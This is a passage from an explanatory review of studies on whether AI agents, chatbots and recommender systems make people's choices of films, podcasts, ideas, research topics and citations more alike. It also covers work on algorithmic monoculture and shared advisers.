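These shifts are small but too consistent across 1,000 people to be chance. The design probably limited them, because the agents could choose only from pages the user already liked. An agent free to suggest any page on Facebook could have moved people further. The results also depend on the measure, since the generic agent narrowed the range of topics but widened the range of personalities. The researchers had to drop 16% of the pairs because an agent, usually the generic one, had not clearly named one of the two pages.

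### Reordering the catalogue

Matz and colleagues added a second study in a later version of the paper, and this one includes real human choices for comparison. They recruited people willing to upload their ChatGPT histories, and GPT-5.2 wrote a 20-line profile of each person from their messages. The 348 participants then chose at least ten films, ten books and ten podcasts from catalogues of 150 each. The pages looked like those of a streaming service, with a row for each genre, and the catalogues deliberately mixed famous titles with little-known ones.

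Some participants saw the titles in random order, some saw them ranked by GPT-5.2 for appeal to a general audience, and some saw them ranked by GPT-5.2 for relevance to them personally. All 150 titles were available in every case.

The order hardly affected what people chose. Eight of the nine comparisons between pairs of orders showed no statistically significant difference, including all six on the two measures of range. The other three comparisons measured distinctiveness, and in one of them people chose somewhat more popular items from the personalised order than from the random one. That effect was small (the published test statistics imply a *d* of about 0.19), and one such result among nine might be chance.

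This result deserves at least as much weight as the agent results, because it's the only part of either study in which a model could influence people who then chose for themselves. The study found no change in range, and with 348 sets of choices for each order, it would probably have detected one a tenth the size of the largest agent effect reported below. The distinctiveness test is less reassuring for films, because it appears to pool raw popularity counts from three websites with very different scales.

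A ranking could matter more in a larger catalogue. Participants had to find ten titles they wanted and could look through 150, while Netflix offers about 7,000 in the United States. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of viewing that starts from Netflix's recommendations comes from the first ten titles in the first ten rows. A film ranked 3,000th is still available, but few people will ever scroll to it.

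A model can rank the options, advise the user by naming a few, or decide for the user. Matz and colleagues tested ranking and deciding, but most people who ask a chatbot what to watch get advice. Unlike a ranking, a short list leaves out most of the catalogue, but the user still makes the choice. The effect of advice is therefore probably between those of ranking and deciding, and could be close to either, depending on how often people take a suggested title.

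### When the agent decides

The researchers next had GPT-5-mini choose from the same catalogues, picking as many items as each participant had. Some agents had no information about the person. Others had the general profile from the ChatGPT history, the person's actual picks in the same catalogue, or both. Agents that saw the person's picks had to choose different items. The researchers tested each agent both choosing all the items at once and choosing them one at a time.

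In the table, a plus sign means the agent's picks scored higher than people's own. The popularity figures now come from outside the study, such as a book's number of ratings on Goodreads. Range is measured by genre and by how much the items' descriptions differ in meaning.

| What the agent knew | How it chose | Distinctiveness | Range of genres | Range of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All at once | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
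| Nothing | One at a time | −2.44 | −0.80 | −0.15 |
| General profile | All at once | +0.74 | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| General profile | One at a time | +0.57 | −0.16 | −0.42 |
| Past picks | All at once | −0.20 | −0.04 | −0.29 |
| Past picks | One at a time | +0.49 | −1.58 | −1.04 |
| Both | All at once | +0.69 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Both | One at a time | +0.71 | −0.83 | −0.65 |

With a *d* of 2.20, the generic agent's set would be more mainstream than a person's about 94% of the time. This number isn't directly comparable with the first study's 0.21, because here the spread comes from people and agents together, and agents' lists may vary less than people's. The gap is still very large. The generic agent also had no information that distinguished one participant from another, yet its picks covered more genres than people's own. A list of hits from every genre can have the same effect as Ana and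 Ben's shared reading list.

The agent with a general profile picked less popular items than people did, but this is weak evidence that it protected their individuality. People's picks were much more popular than a random draw from the catalogue (*d* = 0.98), while this agent's were only slightly more popular (0.24), so it may have matched titles to the profile without giving much weight to how well known they were. Participants with unusual tastes were also generally no more likely than others to get unusual picks from it. Agents that saw people's actual picks reflected these differences in taste much better, particularly when they chose everything at once.

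People's preference for popular titles also weakens the first study's evidence. If Facebook users would themselves have tended to pick the better-known page in each pair, some of the distinctiveness that the agents seemed to remove would have been lost without them.

The participants did not watch or read what the agents chose, or say whether they would have accepted it. The table therefore describes complete delegation, in which every pick takes effect. All the agents ran on OpenAI's models, so the figures may differ for Claude or Gemini.

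### One film at a time

Matz and colleagues conclude that choosing one item at a time increases the loss of both distinctiveness and range. Their results support this for range. Every agent's picks became narrower, though the change in genres was not statistically significant for the agent with a general profile. The results for distinctiveness are mixed. The generic agent and the one with a general profile chose slightly more popular items, the one with past picks chose less popular items, and the one with both hardly changed.

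The prompts may explain why range shrank. A model that lists twelve films in one answer can consider the titles it has already written and add a comedy after several thrillers. When the generic agent chose one film at a time, it saw only the remaining titles in each request, so it had no way to balance the list. For the agent with past picks, the researchers added each new choice to the record of what the person liked, so an early run of thrillers would look like evidence that the person wanted more. This agent might also use up the famous titles in a genre and move on to obscure ones, which could explain why its distinctiveness rose.

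People usually want one film for the evening, so choosing one at a time is closer to ordinary use. But a real user would react to what they watched, and could say they were tired of thrillers.

### How accurate guesses narrow a person's choices

Personalisation can reduce range even when the profile is correct. Suppose a reader picks a crime novel 60% of the time and a history 40% of the time, in no predictable order. An agent designed to match the reader's choices as often as possible should pick crime every time, which gives a match 60% of the time. If it picked crime 60% of the time and history 40%, it would match only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Always picking crime therefore raises accuracy by eight points, but the reader gets no histories, and the effective number of genres falls from 1.9 to 1.

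When an assistant has no profile of a user, its safest guess is whatever most people like, so everyone gets the same popular items. With a profile, its recommendations differ more from one user to the next, but each user's recommendations cluster around their main interest. Matz and colleagues call this a trade-off between distinctiveness and diversity.

The paper's table shows that the trade-off can be avoided. When the agent had both the profile and the past picks, and chose everything at once, its choices were more distinctive than people's and had about the same range. Asking for a whole list and telling the agent more about the person might therefore avoid most of the narrowing, at least in a catalogue like this one.

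### Podcasts on Spotify and films on Netflix

Studies of ordinary recommender systems can show what people listened to or watched. For *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues from MIT and Spotify ran an experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast there. For two weeks in 2019, they all saw a shelf of ten podcasts on the app's home page. For about half the subscribers, a model chose the podcasts based on their music history. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same age group, gender and country.

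People with the personalised shelf played 29% more podcasts. Among those who played any, each person's listening was about 11.5% less varied by category, while the differences between listeners rose by about 6%. The 11.5% figure is hard to interpret because the personalised shelf also attracted extra listeners, but the estimate for people who would have listened either way was nearly the same (11.3%). These results show, in real behaviour and on a large scale, the trade-off that Matz and colleagues describe. The effects shrank quickly, and some disappeared, once the two-week experiment ended.

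Holtz and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Lee and Hosanagar found almost the reverse. Introducing a recommender left each person's range the same or slightly wider, and reduced variety across users. Holtz and colleagues suggest that the algorithm, the setting and the measure of diversity could explain the difference. The result probably also depends on what the recommender replaced. Spotify's personalised shelf replaced a list of bestsellers, and almost any personalisation makes people less alike than a bestseller list does. A recommender introduced where there was none may draw people toward the same items. An assistant with a good profile of each user could make choices more varied across users if it replaces a generic chatbot, and less varied if it replaces browsing.

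When Netflix improved its recommendations, what people watched changed less than what was recommended to them. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) followed more than 8.5 million subscribers for 60 days in 2025. Some kept an unchanged recommender while the rest received each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements reduced concentration, measured as the sum of squared shares, by 5.7% in recommendations but only 1.2% in what people played. Viewers can also search for a title or carry on with a series, which may be why their viewing changed less. The most popular 5% of titles lost share to moderately popular ones, and the least popular half gained almost nothing.

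Zielnicki and colleagues used a statistical model of Netflix viewing to estimate what would happen if everyone saw the same list of popular titles. Concentration would rise by 42.5%, which cuts the effective number of titles by about 30%, and viewing would fall by 12%. An older personalised method, which inferred tastes from patterns in what users had watched, would raise concentration by 37.5%, nearly as much as the shared list. We can therefore tell little about how varied people's choices will be just from knowing that a system is personalised. These results are simulated, and Netflix employed or paid everyone who worked on the two papers.

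It isn't clear whether language models would concentrate choices more than the recommenders they might replace. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that off-the-shelf models often show weaker popularity bias than traditional systems, but warns that they may also amplify it. The finding of weaker bias doesn't conflict with the generic agent's very popular picks, because Matz and colleagues compared the agent with people, not with a recommender.

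### Filter bubbles and homogenisation

A filter bubble forms when people with different tastes each see only what suits them, so their choices hardly overlap. Homogenisation is close to the opposite. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024), a simulation study from the University of Michigan, is relevant to the claim that personalisation reduces both, but doesn't support it.

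In the simulation, 1,000 artificial users each consume one item in each of 100 rounds. Each item has a quality, which everyone values, and a genre, which users like less the further it is from their own taste. Users have only a rough idea of both and rely partly on recommendations. The researchers define the filter bubble effect as the variation between users' average choices divided by the variation within each user's choices.

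Suppose, with invented numbers, that the variation between users is 8 and the variation within them is 4, a ratio of 2. If a recommender draws everyone toward the same blockbusters, the variation between users might fall to 4 while the variation within them stays the same. The ratio drops to 1, so by this definition the filter bubble has weakened by half, although nobody's choices have become broader.

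The simulation produced a similar result. Compared with no recommendations, recommendations based on past consumption weakened filter bubbles and increased homogenisation, but hardly changed each user's range. Most users had tastes near the middle, so items near the middle collected the most views, and the system then recommended them to everyone.

The Spotify experiment found that personalisation made listeners less alike but narrowed what each of them heard, which is a stronger filter bubble by Anwar and colleagues' definition. The simulation found weaker filter bubbles but not less homogenisation. The Spotify result is the better guide to real people, because the simulated users differ in only one dimension of taste.

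In the simulation, recommending high-quality items from less common genres increased both the variation between users and each user's own range.

Delegation doesn't always make outcomes more alike, either. In *Agentic Interactions*, people wrote instructions for AI agents that then bargained for them in an experimental marketplace. The outcomes were, if anything, more varied than when people bargained with each other, and the differences reflected who had written the instructions. Researchers wrote the prompts for the agents that chose films and books, and participants couldn't tell their agents to avoid obvious titles or pick something unfamiliar.

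## Project ideas and research topics

When asked for a business idea, a plot or a research question, language models often repeat themselves and one another, and a person who starts from a model's idea may stay close to it. Two users could in principle get ideas with nothing in common, because the model doesn't have to choose from an existing catalogue as it does when it picks a film.

People end up working on the same things only if their ideas become more alike and they then pursue the similar ones. Most experiments test only whether the ideas become more alike.

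### Two early experiments

For *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (2024), Anderson, Shah and Kreminski recruited 36 people in 2023 for one-hour video sessions. Participants were given four tasks, such as making a stuffed toy more fun to play with, or imagining what would happen if gravity became very weak. They had eight minutes per task to list as many ideas as possible, including ones nobody else would think of. They used ChatGPT for two tasks, and for the other two they used Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards by the artists Brian Eno and Peter Schmidt with vague instructions such as "Turn it upside down".

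The researchers dropped three people who hadn't followed the instructions, then used embeddings to measure how far each idea was from the average of all the ideas for the same task. The mean distance was 0.24 with ChatGPT and 0.28 with the cards (*d* = 0.47), so ChatGPT made the participants' ideas more alike.

Each person's own list was about as varied with ChatGPT (0.65) as with the cards (0.66). By a simpler count, people using ChatGPT produced about 15% more ideas and covered 27% more categories. As with Ana and Ben's reading lists, each person's list became less distinctive without becoming narrower. Anderson and colleagues suggest that people can see when their own list is getting repetitive and add something different, but can't see anyone else's list.

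With only 33 participants, the group result is barely statistically significant. The two tools did not differ significantly in the number of ideas that only one participant had. The ideas people wrote with ChatGPT were also more detailed, which can affect embedding scores. The study compared ChatGPT with a deck of cards designed to provoke odd ideas, so it doesn't show how using ChatGPT compares with thinking unaided.

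Doshi and Hauser (2024) made that comparison in a larger experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults, and randomly assigned each writer to work alone, with the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had received help.

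Writers who could get five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than those who worked alone. Usefulness meant things like whether a publisher might develop the story into a book. The gains went mainly to people who had done poorly on a word test of creativity, and the most creative writers gained little.

The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points when writers could get one idea from GPT-4 and by 0.72 when they could get five. Doshi and Hauser compare these increases with the 8.1-point range between the least and most typical unaided stories. The increases are 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. The range is a rough measure because it depends on two extreme stories, and a shift of less than one point is small. But access to GPT-4 was assigned at random, so the experiment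 is good evidence that access caused the shift.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. Each writer is better off with the model's help and has no reason to give it up, but readers as a group get a narrower set of stories.

### Nineteen studies combined

In *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), de Rooij and Biskjaer pooled 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as a *d* of 0.334. At that size, a piece made with AI is more similar to other people's work than a piece made without it about 59% of the time. They found no sign that the result came from journals favouring positive findings.

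An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), reported a much larger loss of variety, with an effect of 0.863 on a nearly identical scale. That estimate used only six results on variety, from 1,017 participants, and its margin of error put the effect anywhere from about 0.40 to 1.33. The newer figure is probably the better estimate because it draws on far more results.

Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost, reports that ideas converged most in idea-generation tasks, where people had to solve a defined problem such as how to improve public transport. The other three kinds of task in the analysis were open-ended divergent thinking (such as listing unusual uses for a paperclip), writing and visual art, and they showed no clear differences from one another. This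 matters for projects because someone looking for a product or a research question usually has a particular problem in mind.

Most of the 19 studies were laboratory experiments, but some compared published essays or artworks from before and after AI tools became common. These comparisons also found a small but statistically significant loss of variety. They are closer to ordinary life than the experiments, but they are weaker evidence that AI caused the loss, because fashions and the people who publish may have changed over the same years. Still, they make it less likely that the effect occurs only in the laboratory.

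A few of the studies gave people a new task after they stopped using the AI, and their work was still more alike than that of people who had never used it. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary. If it holds up, comparing people who are using a chatbot with people who aren't currently using one would understate the effect, since some in the second group would have used one earlier.

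### Experiments in which variety survived

Some ways of using a model don't reduce variety. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote short argumentative essays with help from either GPT-3, a plain text predictor, or InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions. Essays became more alike only with InstructGPT. This fits the evidence that post-training makes a model's most likely answers even more likely, and it suggests that the loss of variety depends on which kind of model people use.

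Varying the prompt can also help. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by prompting a model to act as ten different characters and collecting 300 story plots. Stories that people wrote from these plots were about as varied as stories by unaided writers. When each writer received a single plot, there was some evidence that the stories were more varied.

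The researchers conclude that the loss of variety may come from giving everyone the same assistant rather than from the technology itself. That seems right, but someone has to supply the variety. In Anderson and colleagues' sessions, 86% of participants pasted the task into ChatGPT word for word. Those who were more inventive, for example by asking for an athlete's or a scientist's answer, did not produce measurably more varied ideas, though there were so few of them that a difference could easily have been missed. A company that builds a brainstorming tool could automatically assign each user a different character, which would be more reliable than expecting users to think of it.

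The loss of variety can be far larger when no person is involved. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared product ideas from people with ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 across five datasets. The models' ideas were less varied in every comparison, with *d* ranging from 0.38 to 5.54. The tasks differ from those in the meta-analysis, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, people may restore some of the variety when they edit a model's ideas and add their own. Only one participant in Anderson and colleagues' study copied a whole ChatGPT answer without changing it.

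### From a list of ideas to a project

An idea written down in eight minutes is only a possible project. People usually have several ideas and pursue one, so how similar their projects become depends on which idea each person chooses.

Suppose 100 would-be founders each list eight ideas for a company. Seven of each founder's ideas are unique, and a chatbot suggested the same eighth idea to all of them. If each founder picks from the list at random, about 12 or 13 will start the same company. If they all think the chatbot's idea is best, all 100 will. The lists are equally similar in both cases, so an experiment that compared only the lists would miss the difference in what founders choose.

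Early experiments suggest reasons why founders might be either more or less likely to pursue a chatbot's business idea. Readers in Doshi and Hauser's study thought that stories from writers with access to AI ideas were more publishable, and founders might likewise find a chatbot's idea more promising than their own. But people in Anderson and colleagues' study gave themselves 48% of the responsibility for ideas they produced with ChatGPT, compared with 64% for those they produced with the cards. Someone who doesn't feel that an idea is theirs may be less willing to spend two years on it. Neither study tracked what people did afterward.

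A founder's skills, savings and contacts, which differ from person to person, also limit what they can attempt. For most people, these limits probably matter more than where an idea came from. A chatbot could have more influence on someone who can choose almost anything, such as a student looking for a first research topic.

### AI methods and the range of scientific topics

Scientific papers record what researchers worked on, so they are a good place to look for projects that have become more alike. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* later accepted, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They applied a language model to the titles and abstracts and identified 310,957 papers (0.75%) that used AI in the research.

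Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But their papers covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues turned each paper into an embedding, took batches of AI papers and of other papers from the same field, and measured how wide a region each batch covered. The AI papers' region was 4.63% smaller, and the gap appeared in more than 70% of the over 200 subfields.

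Hao and colleagues also checked how often papers that cite the same earlier work cite one another. These papers cited one another 22% less often when the earlier work used AI. They interpret this as a sign that many researchers focus on a popular result without engaging with each other, which makes duplicated work more likely.

This study by Hao and colleagues is mostly about techniques for finding patterns in data, so it doesn't prove that chatbots are narrowing science. The most common methods in the AI papers include support vector machines and convolutional neural networks. A biologist who trains a network to recognise cells under a microscope counts as an AI user, but one who asks ChatGPT what to study next and never mentions it in the paper counts as a non-user. The researchers acknowledge that they miss AI use that papers don't mention. If chatbot advice did make topics more alike,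 much of the effect would be in their comparison group.

Large language models are among the frequently used methods in recent papers, and the pattern since 2023 looks similar to earlier periods. The researchers call that part of the analysis preliminary.

Their explanation for the narrowing doesn't carry over easily to chatbots, either. Machine learning needs a lot of data, so researchers who use it move toward questions that already have it. A chatbot can suggest a question about the origin of life as readily as one about a well-stocked protein database. Chatbots may favour popular questions for other reasons, but the study can't show that.

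The 4.63% is also a difference between AI papers and other papers. Most research still belongs to the second group, so the figure doesn't mean that science as a whole now covers 4.63% fewer topics. Some of the gap could reflect shared vocabulary, since abstracts that describe neural networks will resemble one another whatever their subject. Researchers choose whether to use AI, and those already drawn to crowded, data-rich topics may be more likely to adopt it.

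*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers that use AI tend to be more novel and to have more impact, both soon after publication and in the long run, though the benefits depended on how researchers used it. Papers that adapted AI to their own field did particularly well on citations and on the novelty of what they studied. These findings are compatible with the narrowing, because papers can each break with earlier work and still resemble one another.

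### Papers that models recommend

A chatbot can influence a scientist's choice of research topic less directly, by suggesting which earlier work to read. Several audits have tested which papers models suggest. For *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025), Algaba, Holst and colleagues gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of each of 10,000 published papers and asked for as many relevant references as the paper had. The model answered from memory, without access to search.

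The model gave nearly 275,000 references, and the researchers could match only about 43% of them to a real publication. About 90% of the matched references were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field and year. Over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the papers' own references.

A model might cite famous papers correctly but garble the details of obscure ones. Famous papers would then dominate the references that can be matched to real papers, even if the model had cited both kinds. Algaba and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the model's matched references for each paper with an equal number of the paper's own most-cited references. The model's references were still more highly cited. They were also about as close in subject to each paper as its real references, so the model wasn't just listing famous work regardless of topic.

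Newer models show the same preference. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, hid the sentences containing citations in 1,746 papers from 2025 language technology conferences. They showed six models the surrounding sentences and asked them to fill each gap with a new sentence citing real papers. All the conference papers had come out after the models' training data ended. The models chose works with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the works the human authors had cited.

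Liu and colleagues also used a network of who has written papers with whom, and found that people often cite authors close to them in that network, especially to support a claim, while the models cited more distant authors. One researcher might welcome this change from citing colleagues. But if researchers in many different circles replace their colleagues' papers with the same famous ones, their reading becomes more alike.

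People disagreed with or contrasted the work they cited in 19% of citations, and the models did so in 11% to 17%. When the original sentence made such a contrast, the models' replacements kept it 35% to 51% of the time. A student who learns a field from text like this would see fewer of its disputes, and new research questions often come from those disputes.

### Choosing among thirty abstracts

In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether hiding signs of a paper's fame makes models less likely to favour the same papers. They used 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a method for training a small model to imitate a larger one. Each request showed a model 30 of the papers, drawn at random, and asked for a short review or opinion piece citing no more than ten. The researchers kept the real titles and abstracts but invented author names,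 shuffled the years, and hid the journals and citation counts.

Eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all concentrated their citations. The twelve most-cited papers received 23% to 30% of citations, compared with about 16% if the models had picked at random. The effective number of papers ranged from 64 to 83 across the models, while random picking would have given about 110. Each model left out between 2 and 20 papers entirely, although each paper had appeared in about 30 requests.

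The models also largely favoured the same papers, and the overlap was almost as large between models from different companies as between models from the same one. Using a mixture of models therefore only partly reduced the concentration, and even the best mixture kept 55% of the concentration beyond what random picking would produce.

Eight human experts did the same task for 53 of the requests, and their combined choices were no more concentrated than random ones. One person did 41 of the 53, so these choices are weak evidence of what a whole field would choose. The experts only selected papers, while the models also wrote text around their choices. When the researchers asked the models for only a list, the models' choices were still concentrated.

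The models may have tended to choose the same papers because they agree on which abstracts describe the most useful work, or because they recognise well-known papers from their real titles. Alemohammad and colleagues leave both possibilities open, so the result doesn't show that the models chose badly. Either way, scientists who ask different chatbots for help choosing a research topic would tend to read the same papers. In trial runs without the ten-paper limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable preference.

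### Scholars that models recommend

Researchers also ask chatbots whom to contact or invite. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six models to recommend physicists in five kinds of task and checked the names against publication records. The models mostly named real scientists, but were less accurate when a request specified a subfield, a period or a level of seniority. They favoured senior, productive and highly cited people, and under-represented Asian scientists.

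Any number of people can read the same famous paper, but a famous physicist can supervise only a few students. If chatbots send many applicants to the same professor, most will have to look elsewhere, and an equally suitable supervisor may receive no applications.

Details in the request can change which scholars a model recommends. In a later study in the same series, Sanchez-Guzman, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) varied the description of the person asking and found that the stated location affected the diversity of the recommendations most. Requests that mentioned Japan produced accurate but uniform lists, mostly of very productive scholars, while requests that mentioned South Africa produced less accurate lists. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) have built a benchmark that lets researchers separate the effects of model choice from the effects of changes users can make themselves.

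### What scientists read and cite

The audits suggest that scientists who rely on models should cite more famous work, but data on real scientists point slightly the other way. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) used two kinds of record to study what changed when AI tools arrived.

The first was 246 million views and downloads on arXiv, a site where scientists share papers before peer review. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The researchers compared how reading changed after that date among visitors from Bing and visitors from Google. Bing visitors opened books 26.3% more often. The typical paper they opened was about two months newer, and the works they chose had fewer citations.

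The Google group helps rule out trends that affected all of arXiv's readers. But the records can't separate people who used the Bing chatbot from those who used ordinary Bing search, and the chatbot may have attracted new users with different interests.

The second record was 101.6 million citations in papers from three preprint sites. Kusumegi and colleagues trained software to recognise AI-written abstracts, and treated an author's first such abstract as when they adopted a language model. After that, authors were 11.9% more likely to cite books than similar authors who hadn't adopted one. The works they cited were about four and a half months newer and had 2.34% lower citation impact. The result for books was not statistically significant on one of the three sites.

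An AI-written abstract shows that someone used a model for writing, but not that the model found their references. For example, an author might start using a model and move into a new subject at the same time. Newer papers have also had less time to collect citations, which could account for some of the 2.34%. The researchers say they have not established cause. According to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), they also counted only citations they could confirm as real and are studying invented ones separately. The safest reading is that using these models did not push scientists strongly toward famous work, at least up to mid-2024.

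### Whether the results conflict

The studies measure different things:

| What the researchers studied | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o listing references from memory | How often others cite the recommended papers | Much more cited than the real references |
| Six models filling in hidden citations | Citations, and distance between authors | More-cited works by more distant authors |
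| Eleven models choosing among abstracts | Share of citations going to the favourite papers | More concentrated than random picks |
| Scientists using Bing or writing with a model | Type, age and citations of the works | More books, newer and slightly less-cited works |
| Scientists using AI methods | Spread of topics across papers | 4.63% narrower |

The findings come closest to a contradiction on famous papers. Models recommend these papers more often than scientists cite them, yet scientists who adopt models don't cite them more. Search may explain part of this, since GPT-4o worked only from memory in Algaba and colleagues' audit, whereas the Bing chatbot could look things up. Wright and colleagues found that web pages widened the range of claims in models' answers, although search did little to vary the restaurants recommended in American cities. Scientists can also ignore a model's suggestions,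 and many probably use models to polish their prose but still find references as they always have. So the audits can be right about what models recommend even if scientists' reference lists have hardly changed.

Kusumegi and colleagues describe their finding as a shift toward more diverse knowledge, but their measures are averages, which can't be used to tell whether different scientists now cite the same works. If 1,000 researchers each dropped a different paper with 500 citations and all replaced it with the same paper with 20, their average reference would have fewer citations. By this measure their reading would have broadened, even though all of them would now cite the same paper.

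The conflict with Hao and colleagues is even smaller, because they studied mostly different tools and a different outcome. A chemist might cite more varied sources because she used a chatbot to find an old book and a little-known recent paper. She might also choose a more common topic, such as training a neural network on the same public dataset as everyone else in the field.

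## When shared recommendations help and when they harm

The harm from a shared recommendation depends partly on whether an option gets better or worse as more people choose it, and partly on what happens when the adviser is wrong. If a chatbot recommends the same spreadsheet program to a thousand people, they can all open one another's files, but if it sends them all to view the same flat, only one can rent it.

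### The case for the same answer

Many people may get the same recommendation because it is the best one for them. When one option suits almost everybody, more varied recommendations would give some people worse advice.

Popularity also makes a tool more useful. A widely used database, for example, has more tutorials and more programmers who already know it. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, mainly warn about the risks of shared systems, but they acknowledge that sharing saves effort. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, point out that shared writing conventions also help, by reducing errors and making texts easier to understand and judge. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) treats uniform output as undesirable only when it threatens the variety of what people know.

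*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) gives the fullest defence of algorithmic monoculture, in which everyone who makes a certain kind of decision relies on the same algorithm. Critics, including Bommasani and colleagues, commonly object that the same people could then lose out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether or not employers share an algorithm. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many.

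The reply about jobs works less well for products. An employer with one vacancy hires one person, so the next employer has to choose someone else. But a budgeting program can serve every customer at once, so an adviser shared by many customers could leave competing programs with hardly any.

### Shared mistakes and untested options

Suppose an adviser is wrong 10% of the time. If 100 people each consult a different adviser, and the advisers' mistakes are unrelated, about ten people get bad advice. If they all consult the same adviser and get the same answer, there is a 10% chance that everyone gets bad advice and a 90% chance that nobody does. The average number of people who get bad advice is the same, but when the shared adviser is wrong, nobody has a friend with a better answer. Attackers can also reach more people by exploiting a shared mistake, such as an invented package name that several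 coding models produce.

Human advisers share mistakes too. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with non-native accents. Replacing many managers with one algorithm may therefore make hiring decisions less independent of each other, but by less than it seems.

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that a shared adviser may stop trying options too soon. Suppose the better of two cafés has a few bad nights just after it opens. An adviser that always recommends the café with the best record will stop sending people there, so its record can't recover. If one adviser gives up on the better café 20% of the time, five advisers with separate records would all do so only about once in 3,000 times.

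They prove a general version of this for two options with unknown success rates. Over a long enough period, people who share one record are more likely than people split into groups with separate records to end up wrong about which option is better. The theorem is about the groups' combined experience, so people whose own adviser has stopped recommending the better café will keep going to the worse one unless someone combines the records.

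The problem is smaller if some people ignore the advice, if tastes differ enough, or if the adviser experiments with different options. A chatbot does some of this because its answers vary randomly, but this doesn't test options it never names, such as most of the restaurants in the Bali study.

Separate advisers also draw on more varied information than a single one, but shared advice can have the same advantage if it combines their estimates. In simulated hiring, Hedden and Raghavan compared employers with separate estimates of each candidate, employers who all used one such estimate, and employers who all used the average of the separate estimates. The average led to the best hires, followed closely by the separate estimates, with the single estimate further behind. Gathering varied information costs money, though, and the researchers doubt that anyone would always find it worthwhile.

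### A more accurate adviser that leaves both firms worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared adviser can make results worse even when it is more accurate than the advisers it replaces and nothing unusual goes wrong. In the paper's main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available.

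In an invented example, only one of three candidates, Mei, would do the job well. Each firm's own evaluator ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%. The evaluators and the algorithm all order the two weak candidates at random.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list, so one of them gets Mei unless she is ranked last. The chance that one of them gets her is 85%.

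If both firms use their own evaluators, the firm that goes first hires Mei 60% of the time. Otherwise it hires a weak candidate, and the second firm then hires Mei 70% of the time. That 70% is the 60% when the second firm's evaluator ranks her first, plus half of the 20% when it ranks her second, because half the time the first firm has already hired the candidate ranked above her. Overall, Mei's chance of being hired is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88%.

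Each firm is equally likely to go first, so its own chance of hiring Mei is 44% with separate evaluators and 42.5% with the algorithm. Yet each firm does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever its rival does:

| Chance that a firm hires Mei | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

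Both firms therefore switch, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Mei is also less likely to get a job.

The result requires that the firms agree on what makes a good candidate and that their evaluators make independent mistakes. The algorithm also can't be too much better than the evaluators. If it ranked Mei first 80% of the time and second 10% of the time, both firms would gain from using it.

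Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem also requires the rankings to meet two conditions. When two equally accurate, independent rankings put different people first, the first person on either list must still be better, on average, than the second person on that list. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. Both conditions hold in some standard models of ranking errors. In another, the Plackett–Luce model, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

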